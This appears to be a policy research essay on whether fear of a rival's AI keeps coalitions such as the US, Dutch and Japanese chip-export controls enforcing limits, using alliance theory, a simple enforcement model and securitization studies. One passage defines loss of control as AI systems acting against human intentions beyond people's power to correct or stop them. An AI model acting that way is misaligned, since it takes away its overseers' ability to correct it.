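# Fear of a rival's advanced AI and how long coalitions enforce limits on AI

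## What limits, coalitions and fears are in question?

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a small class of very powerful computer chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of those chips and the machines that make them, and several of its allies have adopted parts of the policy. Some researchers want a broader agreement under which states would limit AI development together and check one another's compliance. Both kinds of limits work only while governments keep enforcing them. A government that restricts chip sales must be willing to give up those sales year after year, probably while the market for them grows. Governments may be willing to do so if they fear losing a technological race, a rival's military AI, or AI that escapes human control. The question is whether such fear keeps governments enforcing limits on AI for longer than ordinary trade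 sanctions last.

ASML's sales to China put a rough price on the sacrifice for the Netherlands. ASML is a Dutch company that builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. It expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times. It forecasts total sales of €44 to 45 billion for the year, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a report on the company's results by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The China business that remains after more than three years of Dutch export controls is therefore worth roughly €9 billion a year.

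The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cut into the remainder. It would cover immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation below ASML's best, and support for machines already in China, and it would give allies 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

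### Terms

AI limits are restrictions on building, buying or using advanced AI or the chips it needs, whether one state imposes them on a rival or all parties accept them. A cap on the size of training runs would limit building. The US licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 chip limits buying. A US rule of November 2026 limits use. It aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026).

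An enforcement coalition is the group of states that make a limit effective by continuing to license, inspect, prosecute and penalize. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have been one since January 2023. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky 2026) describes their arrangement as an informal "mutual understanding" whose terms the three governments declined to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell when a member has broken it.

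Denial means withholding technology from a named rival without its consent. The standard example is the American chip controls of October 2022. A universal agreement is open to all states, including rivals, and its limits bind every party. No such agreement on AI exists, but under one proposal states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and let other states verify their compliance.

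Commercial sanctions are ordinary restrictions on trade or finance that one state (the sender) imposes to change another's policy (the target). For example, the United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union from January 1980 to April 1981 in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. A sender can lift a commercial sanction because the target gave way. Denial cannot end this way, since the sender has not asked the target for anything, and any comparison of how long the two kinds of restriction last has to allow for this.

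Backsliding is a state's gradual or open departure from restrictions it had agreed to enforce. The United States, which leads the chip coalition, did this in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China one by one. The change followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Enforcement fatigue is a decline in members' willingness to bear the burden of enforcement as a campaign goes on. An example would be a licensing office that refuses nearly every application in its first year but approves the doubtful ones in its fifth because exporters have worn it down. A government can backslide without fatigue, and the H200 decision looks more like a bargain than a result of fatigue.

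### Why chips

Chips are an easier target for a government that wants to limit AI than researchers, data or finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the usual reasons: chips are physical and highly specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and sellers can withhold access to them.

A finished model has almost none of these properties. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) writes that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which anyone can copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. So the practical time to intervene is before training, when the developer still needs a very large and visible collection of hardware.

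This point of control weakens with time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. With the same chips and training time, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years at the slow end of that range, and fewer than 30 after two years at the fast end. The range is too wide to plan around a particular date, but even at the low estimate, a coalition that only repeats this year's effort will control less each year. To keep up, it would have to track ever smaller clusters or restrict some of the research as well.

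### Who supplies what

Five countries matter most. The equipment and software shares below come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which used industry data from about 2021. The manufacturing and memory shares come from *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| Country | Main contribution | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading AI chip designs (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon); 96% of chip-design software; most types of deposition tool, which lay thin films on the wafer | Many countries design chips, and software is easier to transfer than machines (Lin) |
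| Netherlands | All extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines; 91% of immersion DUV machines | None for EUV; Japan's Nikon for immersion DUV (Lin) |
| Japan | 96% of the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material; 53% of advanced photomasks, the stencils for circuit patterns | The United States makes 40% of advanced photomasks (Lin) |
| Taiwan | The vast majority of capacity for the most advanced processors, and nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, both at the company TSMC | Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips (Lin) |
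| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung | The American company Micron (Epoch AI) |

Taiwan's importance extends beyond the most advanced chips. The book *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) puts the island's share of the world market for contract chipmaking at over 78 percent.

The United States needs a coalition because these skills are spread across countries. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying in December 2024 that she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans." She was worried about pivotal suppliers, countries whose departure alone would let the target obtain what the coalition withholds. The Netherlands is the clearest example, because no other country makes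 EUV machines.

Market share is a poor guide to who is pivotal, though. Nikon made only 9 percent of the immersion DUV machines in Lin's data, but if the Netherlands stopped selling them and Japan did not, Chinese buyers could turn to Nikon, at least to the extent that it could expand production. How much a defection matters also depends on what the target can already make for itself. China has its own AI processors, so high-bandwidth memory to go with them is valuable to it. Epoch AI found an unexplained increase in purchases of this memory in late 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American controls took effect. Chinese toolmakers gained market share in deposition, etching and polishing between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced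 Semiconductors*. If that trend continues, a defection by an American or Japanese maker of etching tools will matter less over time, while a Dutch defection will matter about as much as it does now.

### Three fears

Officials who defend AI limits tend to run several fears together. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, sums up the American aim as denying China the computing power for next-generation AI and for advanced military capabilities. Those are separate aims, and a government could hold either without the other. To separate them it helps to ask whom a government fears, and for doing what. (Whether it then presents the danger to its public as a matter of survival, which scholars call securitization, is a further step.)

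Fear of losing the race is the fear that a rival will get ahead. It draws on what can be called the race narrative, the claim that AI is a contest between states in which the winner gains a decisive and lasting advantage. In December 2023, in remarks that CSIS quotes, Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." On this view, China would harm the United States by getting ahead, even if it did nothing hostile.

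Fear of military AI is fear of what a rival's armed forces would do with it. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, argues for tighter controls to keep China from what the committee calls "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI. This fear leaves room in principle for civilian trade, but American officials deny that there is a safe civilian category. According to Rogowsky, they argue that China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion blurs the line between commercial and military technology, so even a chip sold to a private company may end up strengthening the army.

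Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A government that fears this fears the system itself, which would be as dangerous if an American company built it as if a Chinese one did. A rival matters only as one of several parties that might build such a system, including the government's own companies. Barnett works with a wider class of "catastrophically dangerous" models, which includes those that could help people do mass harm and those that could speed up the development of something worse. The same reasoning applies to much of that class.

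Each fear calls for a different reassurance. A government that fears losing the race wants a lead, and no promise by the rival can replace one. A government that fears the rival's army might accept proof that the chips stay in civilian use, if anyone could provide it. Against loss of control, a government would need assurance that nobody trains the dangerous system. A lead does nothing to prevent loss of control, and could make it more likely if the leader skips precautions to stay ahead. Barnett concludes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. The same government may well have all of these fears at once, and they would then favor different policies.

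### What would count as an answer

The length of time that states enforce a limit is the obvious thing to measure, but it needs careful interpretation. If the chip coalition still exists in 2032, that would not by itself show that fear had held it together. A restriction can also end for reasons unrelated to fear. Zhang reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Dassen has an interest in protecting ASML's sales, but if his prediction came true, governments might drop the controls because they no longer kept anything from China, no matter how afraid those governments still were.

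Strictness needs a separate measure from duration. American controls on advanced chips have been in force continuously since 2022, yet by late 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Licensing decisions, inspections and prosecutions are better evidence of a government's resolve to enforce its controls than the number of chips that arrive, because the buyer's government can also restrict imports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia did not explain the halt. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

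It is harder to tell whether a state would enforce limits without pressure from the leading state. The United States can apply strong pressure through extraterritorial controls, which restrict what firms in other countries may sell. In December 2024 it extended these controls to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, defined so broadly that CSIS reads the rule as covering effectively every chip on earth. The House Select Committee on the CCP likewise recommends "incentives and leverage" to align the Netherlands and Japan. If the Dutch government gives way under the MATCH Act, its compliance will be evidence of American leverage but little evidence of Dutch fear. An ally that kept refusing licences after the United States began granting them would provide much better evidence of its own fear.

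An ally's refusal to go further is ambiguous too. The Dutch government objects to the bill but maintains controls of its own. Allies often lack legal tools that the United States has, such as a blacklist of individual companies. CSIS concludes that these legal gaps only partly explain why allies lag behind, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter.

Enforcement also costs unusually little at the moment, at least for some suppliers, because a company that turned Chinese buyers away could probably sell much of the same output to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, all American, took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. 金融界 reports that ASML's customers expect the industry to stay short of supply until at least 2028, and that ASML's planned expansion, which includes immersion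 DUV machines, falls short of demand. The Dutch government is objecting even under these conditions, and refusing Chinese buyers will cost suppliers more once other buyers have enough.

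## How could fear keep a coalition enforcing, and what else could?

If a coalition gives up more and more trade by enforcing limits, its members need a reason to enforce that also grows, or one that far outweighed the lost trade at the start. Fear of a rival could be that reason. Most of the theory on this comes from the study of military alliances, because political scientists have long asked why some states stay with their partners for decades while others leave within a few years.

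### Threat and trade

In *The origins of alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states join forces against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. The threat depends on how powerful the other state is, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how hostile its intentions seem. Based on distance alone, one would expect Chinese military AI to cause more alarm in Tokyo than in The Hague.

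The same reasoning predicts when alliances fail. Walt (1997) argues in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* that members drift away when the adversary weakens, begins to seem less hostile, or when they find other ways to protect themselves. Export controls that hold a rival back could therefore weaken a technology coalition, because they reduce the rival's power and, with it, the fear that persuaded members to give up sales.

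Failure can also break a coalition. Allies who decide they cannot stop an adversary may make terms with it. Walt's example is Spain and Prussia, which abandoned the coalition against revolutionary France after the French victories of 1794 and 1795. So more fear does not always make a coalition last longer. A government may be very afraid of Chinese AI and still see no point in refusing sales if it expects China to build its own advanced chips whatever anyone does.

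Alliance theory applies to AI limits only by analogy. Walt defines an alliance as a commitment to mutual military support, which the chip coalition lacks, and he explicitly excludes arms-control agreements between adversaries. The theory is therefore a fair guide to how a bloc denies technology to a rival, but a poor guide to a universal agreement that includes the rival.

Joanne Gowa, another political scientist, explained how ordinary trade can add to a military threat. Both trading partners free up labour and capital when they import what the other makes more cheaply, and they can move some of it into their armed forces. Gowa called this effect on the military balance a security externality, because the companies that agree on the price have no reason to take it into account. Trade with an ally strengthens one's own side, but trade with an adversary strengthens the adversary, so governments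 have a reason to block some trade that their companies find profitable.

Importing grain or shoes strengthens a rival's military only indirectly, by making its economy more efficient, and the effect is probably small. AI chips also make the economy more efficient, but the army can use them directly. This is a reason to expect governments to restrict chip sales for longer than grain sales. A sale by one coalition member can also endanger the others. When a Dutch company sells a chipmaking machine to China, the profit goes to the Netherlands, while most of any added military danger falls on Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

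The evidence for Gowa's theory is mixed. If it is right, allies should trade more with one another than with other states, but Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether they do. Those studies also measured how much states trade, not how long a government will keep refusing a trade it wants. Research on how alliances end comes closer to that question.

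### What happens when the threat falls

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, tracked 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 ended when a member broke the terms, and 75 when the partners replaced them with an agreement that carried different obligations. Leeds and Savun count both as premature endings. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 were still in force in 2001 or had given way to a new treaty with the same main obligations. The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average.

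Leeds and Savun measured the threat to each alliance member in each year by adding up the shares of world military and industrial capability held by certain other states. They counted neighbours and major powers that were not the member's allies and whose foreign-policy alignments differed from its own. If the total for either member had fallen by more than 30 percent since the alliance began, they recorded a drop in threat. After such a drop, the risk at any given moment that an alliance still in force would end prematurely was 62 percent higher. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 14 to 132 percent, so the effect could be slight or very large.

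The result also depends on the choice of cut-off. When Leeds and Savun tried others between 10 and 50 percent, the estimate stayed positive but lost statistical significance. For broken alliances alone, the coefficient implies a 37 percent higher hazard, which could easily be chance. The link to renegotiation is somewhat stronger, at about 67 percent, but still weak by the usual standard. The abstract of the published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), lists changes in power, in domestic institutions and in outside alliances as examples of what leads states to abandon an alliance opportunistically. It does not mention a fall in threat.

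Other changes had effects of a similar size or larger. A shift of more than 10 percent in either member's international power raised the hazard of a premature ending by 88 percent, and a change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 percent. A new alliance with an outside state raised it by 226 percent, but Leeds and Savun warn that this figure is probably misleading, since some states look for a new partner because they already want to leave the old one.

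An earlier study supports the threat theory even less. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett, 1997) tested several explanations together on 207 alliances. It found some support for one prediction of the view that states ally to pool their strength, but the result for a second prediction was significant in the opposite direction.

The two studies suggest that alliances become somewhat more fragile when a shared threat recedes, and that fear is one of several things holding them together. Neither study covers the situation that matters most for AI limits, in which the threat stays constant but members must give up more to cooperate. A simple model helps with that case.

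### A rule for a single member

Suppose that a government reviews its policy every year and weighs what enforcement brings it against what enforcement costs. It keeps enforcing while

qL + k ≥ g

with every amount in money per year.

L is the loss the state expects from the rival's advantage if nothing holds the rival back. It represents fear, and any of the three fears can contribute to it. L is large for a government that expects an attack on its territory or the permanent loss of its leading industries.

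The share of that loss that the state's own enforcement removes is q. To estimate it, a government has to compare a world in which it enforces with one in which it alone has stopped. The free-rider problem arises when q is low. If twenty countries could supply the same component and nineteen refuse to sell it, the twentieth may well conclude that its own refusal keeps the component from the rival. If several of the twenty are already selling, one more refusal changes almost nothing, and q is close to zero however frightened the government is.

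A state can also free-ride on protection that others will provide in any case. Walt describes how Charles de Gaulle gained politically at home by taking France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1967. The Soviet threat had hardly changed (L was still high), but France's participation added little to its safety because the American commitment to the rest of Europe protected it anyway.

Free riding may be weaker where allies distrust one another. In *External threat, internal rivalry, and alliance formation*, Niou and Zeigler (2019) modelled enemies who ally against a common danger and found that rivalry between the partners makes them commit more resources and free-ride less. This effect probably doesn't help a chip coalition, because although Dutch and Japanese toolmakers compete for customers, neither country needs to arm itself against the other.

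A pivotal supplier has the least room to free-ride, so its q is high, at least for now. That value will fall if the target learns to make the good itself, or if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It also depends on what the government fears. If it fears loss of control, q is small, because denying chips to one rival leaves every other developer free to continue.

The leading state adds k, which can be a reward for staying or a penalty for leaving, since both make staying the better choice.

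The trade forgone, g, is easy to overstate. ASML still earns about €9 billion in revenue from China each year, but giving that up would lose the Netherlands only the profit, wages and tax that come with those sales, less whatever ASML could earn by selling the same machines elsewhere. However, g should also include losses from any retaliation by the target, and later losses if the target's toolmakers grow in the protected market and start to compete abroad.

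If only g changes, and it grows at a steady rate r from a starting value g₀, a member's patience runs out after

T = ln((qL + k) / g₀) / ln(1 + r)

years. Fear sits inside a logarithm here, so each doubling of it adds the same number of years. At 15 percent growth the cost doubles about every five years. Doubling L therefore buys about five more years when k is zero, and fewer when a fixed reward makes up part of the member's reason to stay.

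### Three members and a rising cost

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on a coalition. Leader A is very afraid of the rival, its ally B lies near the rival and is half as afraid, and C is a distant supplier with little fear. All three are pivotal, so each member's enforcement removes 10 percent of its own expected loss while all three enforce, but only 2 percent once any of them has left. The trade they give up grows by 15 percent a year, and A gives C an incentive worth 2 billion a year.

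| Billions a year | Leader A | Nearby ally B | Distant supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, L | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Loss averted while all enforce, qL | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Added by the leader, k | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total reason to enforce, qL + k | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Trade forgone at the start, g | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Trade forgone in year 3, g | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Reason to enforce once C has left | 4 | 2 | n/a |

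C's cost rises from 3 billion to 3.45 billion in year 1 and 3.97 billion in year 2, just under the 4 billion that staying is worth to it. In year 3 the cost reaches 4.56 billion, and C leaves. A and B are as afraid as before, but enforcement now averts only 4 billion of loss for A and 2 billion for B. Each gives up 7.6 billion in trade, so neither gains by continuing. If the other members had kept enforcing, B would have had reason to stay until year 5 and A until year 10.

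If everyone's fear doubles, enforcement is worth 6 billion to C, which covers its cost of 5.25 billion in year 4 but not the 6.03 billion of year 5. C therefore leaves in year 5, two years later than before. Enforcement is then worth 8 billion to A and 4 billion to B but would cost each of them 10.1 billion, so they stop too.

The least frightened pivotal member therefore sets the coalition's lifespan. If another loyal country could have blocked the same supplies as C, C could have left without reducing what A and B achieved, and the coalition would have lasted until B's patience ran out in year 5. To estimate how long a coalition will last, analysts should first identify the countries that are hard to replace, then determine which of them is least worried. The leading state's level of worry is much less informative.

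The example also shows growing cost outweighing constant fear, which is bound to happen eventually if the growth never stops. But fear of AI could grow too, because more capable systems could make the trade more valuable and the rival more dangerous at the same time. If every L also grows by 15 percent a year, C still leaves in year 5, because the leader's 2 billion has stayed the same and C's own fear never covered the full cost. If A's incentive grows at 15 percent too, C never has a reason to leave.

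A has good reason to pay the others to stay. In year 3 of the original example, C's cost of enforcement exceeds its benefit by less than 0.6 billion, while A's benefit exceeds its cost by more than 12 billion. The coalition breaks up because most of the benefit goes to A and C has to bear its own cost. Extra payments from A could hold it together for some years, but not indefinitely. By year 6, A would have to add about 4.5 billion a year to keep B and C, and its surplus before those payments would have shrunk to 8.4 billion. In year 7, the extra payments would be 7.3 billion, more than the surplus of 6.7 billion.

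### Other reasons to stay

Walt writes that alliance leaders keep partners from leaving by carrying more than their share of the costs, offering material rewards and threatening to punish disloyal governments. In extreme cases they overthrow those governments, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Such leadership works only while the leader still wants the coalition and is much stronger than its partners. It works best on weak partners, who usually have the least to contribute. The Netherlands is far weaker than the United States by most measures, but it has more bargaining power than its size suggests because it is the only source of EUV machines.

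Leaders weigh these costs. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, found that states are less willing to form sanctions coalitions when their foreign-policy preferences differ greatly from those of potential partners, and more willing when a partner would add a lot of pressure. Exemptions can also serve as side payments. Wei notes that when the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2022, they initially exempted Russian diamonds bought by Belgium, uranium bought by France and luxury goods sold by Italy. An exemption lowers g for the country that receives it, but it also benefits the target.

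Shared institutions might also keep states enforcing, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Walt argues that a large alliance bureaucracy produces officials whose careers depend on the alliance and who will defend it after its purpose has faded. In Bennett's data, however, alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted. Leeds and Savun expected alliances with more peacetime military coordination to be harder to break, but found that the hazard of violation roughly doubled with such coordination, and they had no clear explanation. The hazard was 62 percent lower for agreements that also covered non-military matters. Linking an AI coalition to trade or defence cooperation that its members value may therefore do more to keep them enforcing than adding another committee would.

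Democracy could also help keep a coalition enforcing. The book *Why NATO Endures* attributes the alliance's long life to hidden strengths that it developed as an alliance of democracies, and Leeds and Savun found that the hazard of violation was 55 percent lower when the members were democratic. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are all democracies, so they might keep to their chip controls partly because they tend to keep their agreements in general. If so, they should enforce commercial sanctions about as reliably as they enforce the chip controls.

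Some governments may enforce because a domestic industry benefits. An export control on a chipmaking tool hurts the company that makes it but can help a domestic chipmaker by keeping the tool from a foreign competitor. Such motives are hard to detect because, as Walt observes of alliance lobbies, people who plead for their own interests usually do so in patriotic language and often believe what they say. A government may also enforce because doing so costs it little, as is the case for some suppliers during the current shortage of chips and chipmaking equipment.

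Each of these explanations predicts something that fear does not.

| What keeps the member enforcing | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Coercion by the leader | The member approves more sales soon after the leader drops its threats or starts selling to the target itself |
| Side payments | The member asks for new compensation or exemptions at each renewal, and enforces less when they stop |
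| Institutions | Meetings and control lists continue after the member's own threat assessments have softened, but officials rarely update the lists for new technology |
| Protection of domestic industry | The controls cover goods that would help the target's companies compete, and omit militarily useful goods that home companies want to sell |
| Low cost | Enforcement weakens when orders from other buyers dry up |

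If fear keeps a coalition member enforcing the limits, that member should tighten its controls after alarming news about the rival, without new pressure from the leader, and should keep them when they become expensive. Keeping expensive controls is the harder test, because almost any government will tighten a rule that costs it nothing.

Coercion can itself depend on fear. In the worked example, C stays for the first two years largely because A provides 2 billion, and A provides it because A is afraid. The leader's fear can therefore keep a partner in the coalition even when that partner has little fear of its own. But if A comes to see the rival as less dangerous, or finds another use for its bargaining power, C loses its incentive to stay, even though nothing in C has changed.

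### What the rule leaves out

Real governments do not recalculate every year. Officials who have refused a type of licence for a decade will probably keep refusing it until someone tells them to stop, so habit can sustain enforcement long after it stops being worthwhile. Concern for reputation can also discourage leaving. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites research by Douglas Gibler, which found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form alliances later. According to *The art of uncommitment*, American presidents seriously considered ending long-standing alliance commitments several times during the Cold War, and modern leaders often believe that leaving would anger much of the public, even when they follow the treaty's own procedure for withdrawal. Adding a fixed penalty for leaving to the rule would delay every exit in the example. It is uncertain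 how well these findings about alliances apply to export controls, since few voters know which machines their country refuses to sell.

Foresight has the opposite effect. If A and B can see that C will leave in year 3, they may see little reason to give up their own sales in year 2. Delay still has some value, since a rival that gets its chips later may be less dangerous in the meantime. But a company that returns to a market before its competitors can win customers who stay with it, so each member has a reason to leave slightly before the others.

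The rule also treats a government as a single decision-maker. In practice a defence ministry pays most attention to L and a trade ministry to g, and enforcement depends on which of them controls licensing. A change of government can alter the balance while the threat stays the same. Walt gives the example of New Zealand, where left-wing politicians undermined the alliance with the United States and Australia in 1985 and 1986 by closing ports to American warships unless they were certified free of nuclear weapons. Statistical work suggests that such cases are unusual among democracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when new social groups came to support the government, but such changes had no effect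 in democracies.

Finally, a member can do more than stay or leave. It can ask for easier terms, and *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a study of how allies amend their treaties, argues that ignoring a dissatisfied member's complaints raises the risk of a breakdown. It can also keep the controls in place but approve more exceptions, a kind of backsliding Daniel Drezner has studied in sanctions coalitions. In year 3 of the example, C might well announce nothing. It could start licensing older machines, recover part of its 4.6 billion in trade and keep the leader's 2 billion for as long as the leader was willing to overlook the licenses.

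## Who treats AI as a security threat, and how long does alarm last?

The rule in the previous section treats a government's fear as a known quantity, L, but nobody can measure how much a rival's AI will harm a country in ten years. Officials estimate the harm from intelligence reports, company lobbyists, the news and one another, and their estimate can change even if the rival does nothing new. How long fear sustains enforcement therefore depends partly on who persuades a government that AI threatens it, and on how long that belief lasts.

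### From a speech to an exceptional measure

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this kind of persuasion in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the standard text on securitization. A speaker with some authority, usually a politician or an official, declares that something the listeners value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival and that time is short. The speaker then asks for a measure that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or a ban on a normal trade. Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that success shows only that the portrayal was persuasive.

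The American chip controls of October 2022 fit this pattern. The Biden administration said that China's access to advanced chips endangered national security, and it stopped companies from selling products that they had treated as ordinary merchandise. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, counts the controls as a successful securitization. But the argument succeeded with an American audience, and convincing Congress does not convince the Dutch parliament, which has its own exporters to consider and its own view of China. An allied government can also accept the danger but reject a particular measure. The Dutch government, for example, keeps its own controls but objects to the MATCH Act. If the leading state wins compliance through pressure instead of persuasion, it will have to keep up the pressure.

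Warnings about a rival's AI can increase the threat they describe. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that American AI companies address their warnings about China to officials in Washington, but that Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subordinate, they have a strong reason to speed up their own AI development.

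Securitization affects how long limits last because it changes how a government weighs costs. In ordinary politics, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe it, officials trade one good off against another. A government that believes its survival is at stake does much less of this, so it gives little weight to the trade forgone (g in the rule). When the alarm subsides, lost trade matters again. The American decision of December 2025 to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chip looks like a return to ordinary politics. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that the decision reflected a belief that the sales could earn revenue and entrench American standards without risking the American lead. An administration that saw the chips as a matter of survival would probably not have weighed costs and benefits this way.

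### How governments talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the news media. They sorted passages under thirty codes and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" had 255.

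The study found two ways of speaking about AI within the US government. In one, officials name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action. In the other, they describe dangers with no clear perpetrator and call for precautions and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, used the first and mentioned China 696 times in its report. Militarization accounted for 10.7 percent of the coded passages in that report and regulation for 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, militarization accounted for 1.6 percent and regulation for 20.3 percent. Most scientific statements described a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing that scholars call macrosecuritization.

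The documents had different purposes, and a commission on national security would be expected to write about adversaries. The sample is also small, and word counts cannot show whether anyone accepted the message. Still, the differences are useful evidence that there was never a single American view of AI as a threat. Coalition partners would have learned to fear different things depending on whether they heard the commission or the executive order.

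Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing AI as a risk allows more sustainable and cooperative policy than treating it as a threat from an enemy. This is plausible, because routine regulation does not need a permanent sense of emergency, but the American record so far is evidence against it. Biden's order, their main example of the language of risk, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The chip controls, which officials justified by pointing to an adversary, survived the same change of president in a looser form. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a policy aimed at a named rival has more defenders when the government changes.

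Comparisons between countries show that a shared vocabulary guarantees little. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They linked words within fifteen words of each other, then measured which terms had the most connections and which were closely associated with "safety".

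| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms linked to other influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest companions of "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, testing |

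The EU, the US and China all write about safe AI, but European officials mean a product that has passed its checks, American officials mean a system that works reliably, and Chinese officials mean a service that does not disturb public order. Guo and Zhang's European and American examples, the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, mostly govern AI at home, so their study offers little evidence about export controls. It does give a reason to distrust summit declarations as evidence of common fear, because a government that worries about uncertified products has no particular reason to stop selling lithography machines to China.

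European defence ministries may also be alarmed about military AI for a different reason, the threat from Russia. Chatham House, the London research institute, attributes much of the recent surge in spending on military technology to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It estimates that European venture investment in technology with both civilian and military uses was about 80 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024.

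Max explains why some of these warnings succeed and others fail using construal-level theory, psychological research on how people think about things at different distances. People tend to imagine distant things in abstract terms and familiar things in detail. Hardly anyone has seen a Chinese military AI system, so a frightening description of one meets little resistance. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can weigh a warning about it against their own experience. Max therefore expects governments to find it easier to securitize secret state programmes than commercial AI. European companies that have done well in China may resist the American account for the same reason.

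If this is right, fear of a rival's military AI should last longer than fear of its consumer products, because experience rarely corrects it. Max presents the idea as a framework for others to test and offers no measurements. However, people who become familiar with a technology can learn about its faults as easily as its benefits. For example, a system that has just broken into a company's network is both familiar and alarming.

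### The race narrative and its critics

The second Trump administration quickly adopted the race narrative. In January 2025 the president signed an executive order that called for "global AI dominance". In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". In July the White House published an action plan whose title included a pledge to win the race. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the premise is that the country that achieves dominance will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. In October 2026 Trump set up a task force to keep the United States ahead in what he now calls "super intelligence".

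Officials who speak of an AI race have also used that language to justify chip sales. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Winning can mean having the best models, which is a reason to keep chips from a rival, or having the world build on American technology, which is a reason to sell them widely, perhaps even to China. A leader can switch from one meaning to the other and still appear just as afraid of losing.

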